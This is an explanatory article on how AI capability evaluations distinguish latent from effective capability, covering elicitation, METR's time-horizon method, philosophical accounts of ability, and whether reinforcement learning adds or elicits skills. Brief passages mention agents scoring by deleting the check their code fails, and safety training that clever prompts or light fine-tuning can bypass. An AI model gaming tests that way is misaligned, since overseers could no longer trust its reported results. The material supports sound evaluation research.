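# Latent and effective capability of AI systems

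## Models, systems and capability tests

Latent capability and effective capability are two measures of what an artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Latent capability is the best performance anyone could get from a trained model with a stated set of methods and a stated budget. Effective capability is the performance of one particular AI system with the instructions, tools and limits it has in use. The two can differ widely, and much of the argument over whether AI models are dangerous depends on which one people mean.

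An experiment in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) gives a sense of the gap between latent and effective capability. Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002 on school arithmetic in two ways. They first asked for the answer straight away. They then tried adding the words "Let's think step by step" and letting the model write out its working before they asked for the answer. Without any retraining, the second method raised accuracy on MultiArith, a collection of word problems that take several calculations, from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, another collection of this kind, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

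The added words helped mostly on problems that have to be worked through. On SingleEq, a set of easier problems that don't take several steps, accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 78.0%, and on a test of common sense it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Developers now train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. Current leading models do this by default, so users no longer need to ask for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such AIs reasoning systems and credits the method with large gains in mathematics, coding and science.

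### Weights, training and the system around a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a fixed design, called the architecture, and a huge set of adjustable numbers, called the weights. The weights determine how the model turns input into output. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its reply one token at a time.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each error. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers. They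 also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, such as a human rater's approval or a correct solution to a maths problem. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests at this stage.

Whoever runs the finished model decides the rest of the system. The prompt is the text the model receives. A company that offers a chatbot usually puts its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. It may also connect tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and add filters that block harmful requests or replies. A scaffold is an ordinary program that connects these parts. It passes the model's output to a tool, returns the result to the model, keeps track of the work so far and prompts the model for the next step. Engineers call a model that pursues a goal in this way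 an agent. The computation used while a model works on a task is its inference compute, which people usually count in tokens.

A model consists of its architecture and weights. An AI system is the model plus everything around it in use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The same weights can also be used in a coding agent, a customer-service line or a criminal's private set-up, each of which is a different system.

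The difference matters for safety. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues imagine a model with no skill at cyberattacks. If someone puts the documentation for attack software into its system prompt, the resulting system may have that skill, because the model can use what it has just read. They also stress "affordances", the resources and opportunities to act that people have given a system. A model may be able to operate a web browser but unable to browse because it has no internet connection. A company that adds the connection changes what its system can do without changing the model's weights.

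### A capability test from start to finish

A capability test score depends on the tester's decisions as well as on the model, though readers tend to take it as a fact about the model alone. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the settings, tools and token limit in the description of what was tested, alongside the model's name and version. Testers do not yet make these decisions uniformly. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

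How a model should be tested depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes two main purposes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A tester who wants to know whether a prompt works better with one model than with another should hold prompts and settings constant. To find out what a model is capable of, a tester has to find the conditions under which that model does well, and these differ from model to model. The two testers can therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same questions without either being mistaken.

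The tester next chooses the field, difficulty and form of the tasks, and each choice limits what the score can support. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes one full procedure. The procedure uses over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled people to attempt most of them, to estimate how long each takes a human expert. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and gradable by computer, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier work. Testers also have to guard against questions that appeared in the model's training data, since it may have memorised the solutions.

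The tester then configures the system. METR picks a scaffold, which may be one that researchers use for testing, such as ReAct or Triframe, or a commercial coding product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It tries the combination on a small set of practice tasks and fixes any problems before moving to the larger set used for the final score. The International Network likewise tells testers to keep these sets apart, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. A tester who tunes a prompt on the questions used for the final score may find one that works for those questions and few others. The Network also lists many settings to record, including how much the model may reason before it answers, how random its choice of words is, and which company's servers run it, since the same model can differ materially in ability between providers. The list also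 includes whether safeguards are on, which may decide the whole result on a dangerous task.

The tester also sets a budget, and the final score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because its budget was too small or because it lacked the ability. In METR's procedure, each agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and each attempt ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. For *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a METR researcher allowed 8 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-5, whatever the scaffold. To check whether the commercial scaffolds might need more, the researcher plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, counting every unfinished run as a failure. A sudden rise close to the limit would suggest that the agent was short of tokens and submitting hurried answers.

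Scoring a test often involves choices that affect the result. One of the tests that Kojima and colleagues used describes a coin that several people flip or leave alone, and asks whether it still shows heads. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 12.8% when the researchers used one wording to request the answer and 53.8% when they used the phrase "The answer is". Guessing on a yes-or-no question should score about 50%, so the 12.8% is probably due more to answers in a form that the scoring program could not use than to bad reasoning about coins.

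Testers also decide which failures to count. In an earlier set of guidelines, METR (2024) separated "spurious" failures from "real" ones. If a bug cuts off the instructions, or the tester has set the wrong token limit, the failure is spurious, and the tester should either fix the problem and rerun the task or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea and there is no obvious fix, the failure is real and counts. METR classed refusals on ethical grounds as spurious, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. That makes sense for a tester who wants to know what a thief could do with stolen weights, but overruling refusals would spoil a measurement of what an ordinary customer could get from the product. METR offered the scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation with it.

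Corrections can also lower a score. Agents sometimes get points without doing the task, for instance by deleting the check that their code fails. METR uses software to search its records for such cases, and human reviewers then decide which runs to rescore.

Finally, the tester turns hundreds of results into one number. METR fits a curve that relates the time a task takes a human expert to the agent's chance of success. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is necessarily shorter. For GPT-5 the 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every task of about that length. In May 2026 METR added a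 notice that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

How repeated attempts are combined can matter as much as any of the preceding factors. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five, and attempts are independent. Its average score is 20%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 20% is the relevant figure for an accountant who needs the right answer every time, while the 89% is more useful to an attacker who can try ten times and can tell when an attempt has worked.

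### Elicitation and the question of danger

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers write prompts that encourage planning, give the model tools, generate several answers and keep the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. They can also fine-tune the model if they have access to its weights. NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation", and the International Network notes that a tester may elicit only the level of performance that the test's purpose requires, rather than the maximum.

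The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a tester measured and the performance better elicitation would have shown. In the 2022 experiment, a tester who asked only the plain question would have reported 17.7% on MultiArith and missed the gap. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score by 61 percentage points, and Kojima and colleagues reached 93.0% with the same model by first showing it eight worked examples. The model's latent capability on these problems was therefore at least 93.0% with prompting alone. A homework app that sent it bare questions would have had an effective capability close to 17.7%.

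A capability test can usually show only that a model can do at least as much as it did in the test. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound, because someone with a better scaffold, more computing power or a better understanding of the model's strengths may get it to do more. Sometimes this happens long after release, as *The Elicitation Game* points out, when many people may already have the weights. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the conditions of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and treats a capability claim that omits them as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

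Tests can also overstate capability. Bengio and colleagues use the similar phrase "evaluation gap" for the finding that systems often do better in tests than in practical work, where tasks are less tidy. The same test can understate what an expert could get from a model, because it uses too little elicitation, and overstate what an ordinary user would get, because its tasks are too tidy.

The difference is an inconvenience for a homework app, but it matters more when AI companies use capability tests to decide how dangerous a model is. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name in advance certain abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as significant help to novices in making biological or chemical weapons, and then test whether a new model has them. Developers use the results to help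 decide which safeguards to add and whether to continue development.

Suppose a tester switches off a model's safeguards, builds a scaffold for attacking computer networks, and allows 50 million tokens per attempt. The agent breaks into a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. The public chatbot built on the same weights refuses the request, has no command line, and stops after a few thousand tokens. The tester reports that the model can break into networks, and the company replies that its product cannot. Both have described their evidence correctly, but a legislator who hears only the word "can" has no way to tell that they are talking about different things. A claim that a model can do something dangerous may refer to the most that anyone could get from its weights, the most that a particular kind of attacker could get, or what the system on sale will do.

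## What it means for a model to have a capability

People disagree about whether a model can break into networks partly because the meaning of "can" is unsettled, for machines and for people. Philosophers have worked on the human case for more than a century. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on that work to explain what it means to say that a model has a capability and what evidence would support the claim.

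### Success that isn't a coincidence

A single success doesn't show that a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any given correct answer that a language model has produced, but nobody would say it knows law or chemistry. A model with an ability has to succeed reliably over a range of questions. How reliably it must succeed depends on the ability, and for something like hate speech, a single success may be enough to worry about.

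A single failure doesn't show that a system lacks a capability. The paper's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes when he is distracted or the room is dark. Bad lighting makes him perform worse, but he still has the skill. Similarly, a poor prompt can make a language model perform worse at something it is capable of doing.

Harding and Sharadin take the working view among machine-learning researchers to be that a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X. They think this is too generous. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies 57. The answer is correct, but the model has only followed the instruction. If the prompt always contained the right answer, almost any model would appear good at mathematics.

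They therefore add the condition that the model is "trying" to do X, meaning that the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They don't mean that the model has a will or intentions. A model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X, across many questions, whenever it is trying to.

To find out whether a model is trying to add, a tester changes the input and watches the output. Suppose the model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?". The tester first changes 23 to 24, and the answer should change because the sum does. The tester then rewords the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34", and the answer should stay at 57 because the sum is the same. A model told to output 57 fails the first test because it still outputs 57 when the sum is 58. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 might output 57 by chance,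 but its answer would probably change when the tester replaced "+" with "plus".

A model can pass this test and still be bad at addition. If it always answered one too low, its output would still respond to the right changes and ignore the others, so it would count as trying to add but failing.

Researchers already run experiments of this kind. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that three shortcuts explained much of its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did much worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

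The paper acknowledges that its test has limits. The test uses only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. In translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so the tester has few harmless changes to try. Harding and Sharadin suggest that in such cases researchers may have to examine the model's internal computation. Their procedure also measures the success rate only among outputs that count as attempts, so if a model attempts only a few questions, the result is based on a very small sample.

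### Where the model ends and its conditions begin

Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the function that its weights and architecture compute. This function takes in a list of tokens and gives a score to each token that could come next. They exclude the rule for choosing a token from those scores, the prompt, any filters and the program that cuts text into tokens. They admit that this definition is largely a convention, but they chose it because testers vary these things from one test to the next, and it makes sense to count as part of the model only what testers hold fixed.

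If prompts are background conditions, a better prompt gives the model no new ability. On this view, when Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", they found conditions in which text-davinci-002 could show an ability it already had. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish worked examples, which help the model attempt the right task, from step-by-step reasoning, which raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

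Filters don't remove a model's abilities either. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together couldn't produce such output, but the model alone still could, and anyone who got hold of the weights could run it without the filter. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, and a hard enough shake might still break it.

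Fine-tuning changes the weights and so, on this account, produces a new model. But Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training based on human raters' approval leaves most abilities in place. This training changes the weights relatively little, a small amount of further training can undo it, and clever prompts can bypass it. In their view, the model tries harmful tasks less often after this training but is no worse at them when it does try.

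Imagine safety training so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to insist that it can produce hate speech. The same difficulty came up long ago for human abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts Keith Lehrer's example of someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but is unable to choose to.

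Harding and Sharadin have a fix they could adopt if needed. They could require that some action leading to X be practically available to the model, and measure availability by how likely the model is to take that action. The fix seems right, but it makes the account depend less on what the model would do if it tried and more on how often it actually does it. A tester can measure that frequency more directly by counting refusals as failures and then searching for conditions in which the refusals stop.

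### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, ask instead what an AI system could do where it is deployed, so that auditors can tell when a change in circumstances calls for a new check. They sort capabilities by affordances.

A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities include those and whatever it could do after gaining more affordances through its own actions.

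A trained model in cold storage is absolutely capable of working as a chatbot, but not contextually or reachably capable, because someone would first have to load it onto a computer and run it. A web-browsing model without an internet connection is absolutely but not contextually capable of browsing. The paper suggests that a system such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided. If it has a web browser, it is reachably capable of the addition, because it can find and use an online calculator.

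Giving a system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities, which already allow for every affordance. By contrast, while a model is being trained on a fixed body of text, it can only predict the next piece of text, but its absolute capabilities may be growing quickly. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine decisions to expand a system's affordances as well as decisions about training.

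Both accounts allow a system to have an ability that it currently has no way to use, and Harding and Sharadin's contrast between a general ability and a "deployment-specific" one is close to the contrast between absolute and contextual capability. The accounts differ on whether some abilities belong to the model or to the larger system. If the system prompt is filled with documentation for attack software, Sharkey and colleagues credit any resulting skill to the system and not to the model. Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as only a background condition, so if the model uses the documentation competently, and doesn't merely repeat it, the model had the ability all along. The two groups could therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the model can carry out cyberattacks.

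Each account also has something the other lacks. Harding and Sharadin treat background conditions as things that testers or developers set, but an agent can alter its own conditions, for instance by downloading a tool. Sharkey and colleagues cover that case with reachable capability. They exclude arbitrary or random behaviour but offer no test for coincidence. Their absolute capabilities are also very broad, because "any hypothetical set" of affordances would include a telephone line to a helpful expert, which would let a system do most of what the expert can.

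### A notation for latent and effective capability

Neither account gives an evaluator a number to report. Getting one requires a fixed set of tasks and a rule for what counts as success. Let s(w, c, b) be the success rate of weights w on these tasks in configuration c with budget b. The configuration includes the prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling settings and safeguards. The budget is the computation allowed for each task, including repeated attempts. Refusals count as failures.

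For a system deployed with configuration c₀ and budget b₀:

effective capability = s(w, c₀, b₀)

In the formula for latent capability, E is the stated set of configurations, B is the largest budget allowed, and max picks out the highest success rate:

latent capability = max s(w, c, b), for c in E and b ≤ B

Apollo's terms fit this scheme fairly well. For contextual capability, E contains only the current configuration. For reachable capability, it contains the configurations that the system could bring about by its own actions, and for absolute capability, every configuration anyone could imagine. A yes-or-no claim that a model "can" do something also needs a threshold that the success rate has to pass. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability as a probability of success under a limit on computation, and uses a threshold to exclude lucky guesses. Tasks on which the probability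 is practically zero are beyond the model, and those between zero and the threshold are ones it is still learning.

Other recent work also makes capability depend on stated conditions. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) gives a model up to three scores for the same task. They measure its success with no help, with correct answers supplied by the tester for the steps the task builds on, and with false answers supplied for those steps.

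The table below applies the notation to a single set of weights. The numbers are invented. Each is the share of programs in which the system finds a hidden security flaw.

| Configuration | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot, safeguards on, no tools | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Plain prompt, safeguards off, no tools | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Evaluators' scaffold with a command line | 9% | 38% | 46% |
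| Security firm's scaffold, with copies of the model checking one another | 3% | 41% | 63% |

If the chatbot stops after 10,000 tokens, its effective capability is 4%. If the evaluators try the first three configurations with up to 1 million tokens, they find a latent capability of 38%. They find 46% if they raise the limit to 10 million tokens, and 63% if they also think to include the security firm's scaffold. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the latent capability is only 12% even with all four configurations in E, because the scaffolds run out of tokens before they finish the work.

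So "the latent capability of these weights" is undefined until someone specifies E and B. The figures 12%, 38%, 46% and 63% are all correct for different choices of E and B, and the elicitation gap depends on the same choices. Evaluators who reported 38% would have missed 25 percentage points relative to the full table, but none relative to the E and B they had set.

A product can also outperform what the evaluators measured if its configuration lies outside their E or its budget exceeds their B. If the security firm sells its scaffold with 10 million tokens per program, its product's effective capability is 63%, above the 46% the evaluators found with the same budget.

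Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a configuration that many evaluators would leave out. They recorded how a small model's internal activity on the same questions differed before and after post-training. They then translated that difference into a form that fitted a larger base model and added it to the larger model's activity as it ran, without changing its weights. With this addition, the larger base model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained version of the larger model scored 67.8%. An evaluator whose E contained only ordinary runs of the base model would have reported 61.1%, and one who went on to test the post-trained version would still have underestimated what the base weights could do.

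Evaluators can also overestimate a capability, because the best of many scores is usually partly luck. Suppose ten configurations all have a true success rate of 30%, and an evaluator tests each on a separate sample of 100 tasks. Chance alone will spread the scores by several points, and the highest will average about 37%. Retesting the winning configuration on new tasks gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate, but another member of E may still have a higher one.

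The definition is too broad if E allows unlimited training, because almost any weights would then count as capable of almost anything their architecture can learn. For the definition to cover fine-tuning, c has to contain a training recipe, and s becomes the success rate of the resulting weights. Harding and Sharadin point out that fine-tuning differs from training a new model only in degree, since both start with some set of weights and adjust them. With enough data and computation, a developer could start from random weights and end with a model that performs at an expert level in chemistry.

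E therefore has to limit training, for example by the number of examples or the amount of computation. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computation needed to bring out an ability could measure how deeply it was hidden. Balasubramanian and colleagues make a sharper distinction, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given round of training brings out an old ability or teaches a new one.

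Unlimited budgets cause a similar problem. Given enough attempts and a checker to recognise a correct answer, even UNIFORM would eventually write a working program. Unlimited help in the prompt is also a problem. Before adding a configuration to E, the evaluator can use the test for coincidence to check that the model's answers depend on the question and don't simply come from the prompt.

Voudouris and colleagues object to the use of a single success rate, which the notation has so far taken for granted. They compare it to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in several objects, such as a piece of chocolate and someone's hand, and counting how many melt or flinch. If five of eight react, the tea's temperature is recorded as "62.5%". The figure would rise with hotter tea, but it depends on which objects happened to be available, and it can't be extended to liquids much hotter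 than any tried before.

Voudouris and colleagues propose to measure a capability as a relationship, written p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π stands for features of the situation that make it harder or easier, and θ for properties of the system. For arithmetic, π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the sum involves. The tester varies these while holding the system fixed and plots how the chance of a correct answer falls. With a good theory of difficulty, the tester could also use such a curve to estimate performance on tasks that are too dangerous to run. Voudouris and colleagues concede that AI research doesn't yet have such theories, and they offer the arithmetic case as an illustration, without measurements.

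This complaint about averages is fair, but it is not a reason to drop E and B. An evaluator can draw a separate curve for each configuration and budget. METR does something similar when it relates success to how long a task takes a human expert. Voudouris and colleagues themselves list tool availability and deliberation time among the features that π might include.

### Is latent capability an empty notion?

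A sceptic could take the table as evidence that "latent capability" is an empty notion. A developer who wants a low number can choose a narrow E and report 12%, while a critic who wants a high one can choose a wide E and report 63%. If both are right, perhaps there is no fact about what the weights can do.

Philosophers have had this argument about people. Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, held that saying something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts. An ape can't speak Finnish, but Lewis can if the relevant facts are those about his larynx and nervous system. He can't if they include the fact that he never learned the language. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, reports a complaint by James Van Cleve that matches the sceptic's. If Lewis were right, there would be no answer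 to whether a man facing a crocodile can escape, because he could relative to some facts and couldn't relative to others.

Human abilities are also relative to conditions, but people still talk about them usefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve now, and it would be strange to call her skill an empty notion. Some physical quantities depend on conditions too. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 70°C on top of Everest, so a careful chemist states the pressure. Lewis's advice was to choose a set of facts and stick to it. A developer who reports 12% for one E and a critic who reports 63% for another don't contradict each other, and each can check the other's figure.

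The reply works only if some choices of conditions are better than others. Garrett points out that Lewis's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with the fact that Donald Trump is president, so relative to that fact alone he can speak Finnish, which is absurd. An E that allows unlimited training makes "can" equally useless. The notation avoids part of this problem because s counts actual successes, not mere compatibility, but it still needs sensible limits on training, help and attempts.

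A model's abilities need not depend on the interests of whoever is talking about them. Once the tasks and scoring rule are fixed, the weights determine every cell of the table, including those nobody has measured. A speaker's interests decide only which cells to ask about. If one model does at least as well as another in every configuration and at every budget, its latent capability is at least as high for any E and B. More often, one model does better with a plain prompt and the other with a scaffold, so the ranking depends on the choice of E and B.

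Van Cleve's man does get an answer, because his situation supplies the relevant facts: how fast he can run and how close the crocodile is. Someone deciding whether to release a model is also in a particular situation, with particular people likely to get access to it, which narrows the choice of E.

The comparison with people is weakest when it comes to the conditions a claim of ability assumes. Everyone knows roughly what a tennis player needs in order to serve, so "she can serve" is clear without stating the conditions. People don't have a similar shared understanding of what a language model needs, and the usual tools and setup change as engineers build better scaffolds. A report that a model "cannot" find security flaws may therefore be true under the conditions its first readers have in mind but misleading a year later, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

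## Whether post-training adds abilities or brings them out

A claim about latent capability has to specify how much training is allowed, because enough training can teach a model almost anything. But this limit doesn't settle what a particular round of training did. If a pretrained model scores 10% on a mathematics test and 28% after reinforcement learning, the training may have added an ability or made the model use one it already had.

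Whether an ability is latent or missing affects how much a low score should reassure an evaluator. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a missing one takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. A model with the latent ability and a model without it may get the same score before training, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by that score.

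Most of the recent debate concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards the correct ones. The training algorithm can only reinforce what the model has already produced. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. This gives some reason, even before any experiment, to suspect that this kind of training mainly brings out abilities the model already had.

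### Looking for rare successes

Researchers test this suspicion by giving the original model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would almost always fail an ordinary test with one attempt, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 256.

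Researchers usually generate more than k attempts per problem to get a steadier estimate. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a correct one. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Repeated attempts can also be a practical way to use inference compute, but here researchers use them only to test what the model can do, and they identify the successes with an answer key.

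*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images, mostly using Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of openly available models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion weights on 821 mathematics problems held back from training.

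| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on a single attempt nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by five points. Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 training steps, when pass@256 fell by less than one point. On MATH500, an easier set, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% over those steps before falling to 95.4%. The paper therefore gives stronger evidence that training added few new solutions than that it destroyed old ones.

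The lists of solved problems fit this reading. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, the original model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about fifty programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the original model missed.

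*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school arithmetic problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29.

Yue and colleagues got a different result when they tested distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model beat the original at every value of k they plotted, probably because distillation shows the model solutions it might never have produced itself. So even if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, that isn't true of post-training in general.

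### Lucky guesses and longer training

A lucky guess also becomes more likely with more attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts. Language models guess better because they can often narrow down the plausible answers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights with its reinforcement-trained version, and had a smaller language model check each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained version kept its advantage up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The 2025 problems are better evidence because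 they came out after the original model's training data cutoff. The advantage was much less clear on two easier tests, where the original model soon found valid solutions too. The trained version showed no improvement on a test with many physics problems.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked some of the solutions by hand. Among the hardest problems that the original model solved, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 arithmetic problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. These samples are small. Wen and colleagues judged far more solutions, but they used a fallible model to do it. The original models also overtook the trained ones in the same way on programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Lucky guesses probably inflate the original models' scores on hard mathematics, but they don't explain the whole pattern.

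Another reply is that the training runs were too short. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a model with only 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 hours of processor time, on a mix of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The researchers periodically reset the reference model that keeps training from drifting too far, which let the model keep improving after progress had stalled. Scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But these are single-attempt scores, which both sides of the argument expect training to raise.

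*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that much of the early gain came from putting answers in the expected format. Restarting a run that seemed to have levelled off and continuing it for 2,000 steps raised accuracy under a lenient marking scheme from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper interprets this as a modest but real gain in reasoning. The result shows that improvement can continue after an early plateau, but not whether the model could already solve the extra problems on rare attempts before the restart.

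*KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved an agent that searches through documents to answer questions, both with one attempt and with several. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result in two attempts was better than the original model's best in sixteen. The paper concludes that training taught the agent something new, but sixteen attempts are too few to establish that. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the original models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones, so the original model in *KARL* might also have caught up if given more attempts.

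### Tasks the original model never solves

A task that the original model fails every time makes a better test. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such tasks from Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by their coloured patterns. They invented a new programming language for the game and generated new puzzles, so no solution in that language could have been in the pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

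Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and the model began to solve whole puzzles, though less than 1% of the time. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and for about 450 steps almost nothing changed. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and by the end the model solved all the test problems.

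This is the debate's clearest case of reinforcement learning producing a skill that the original model didn't show. The 12,800 failures suggest that the original model's success rate was below about 0.02%. In a separate set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, however, the trained models did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution, though they coped with harder versions and with combinations of familiar skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same for mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

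When a model earns no reward because it never solves a problem, training on easier versions can help, as partial credit can. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that never solved a hard search problem learned to do so after the researchers mixed easier versions into the training. Some such help may be necessary. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when rewards depend only on the final answer, any post-training method may in the worst case need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the original model. This worst-case result is weak evidence about typical tasks, but it is consistent with the failure of ordinary reinforcement learning on problems the model never solved.

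*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests how a new ability could come from old ones. It classes a task as impossible if the model never succeeds in 128 attempts, reliable if it succeeds at least 12.5% of the time, and a rare success otherwise. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Training that raises each step to 70% raises the whole to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The problem goes from looking impossible to being reliable without the model learning any new kind of step.

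To test this, the researchers invented algebraic systems, such as sums in a coded number system. They trained models from three families only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. After training, the models reliably solved 22.6% of the tasks that had counted as impossible, with an average success rate of about 60%. Some Llama and Gemma models got worse at single operations they had previously done well.

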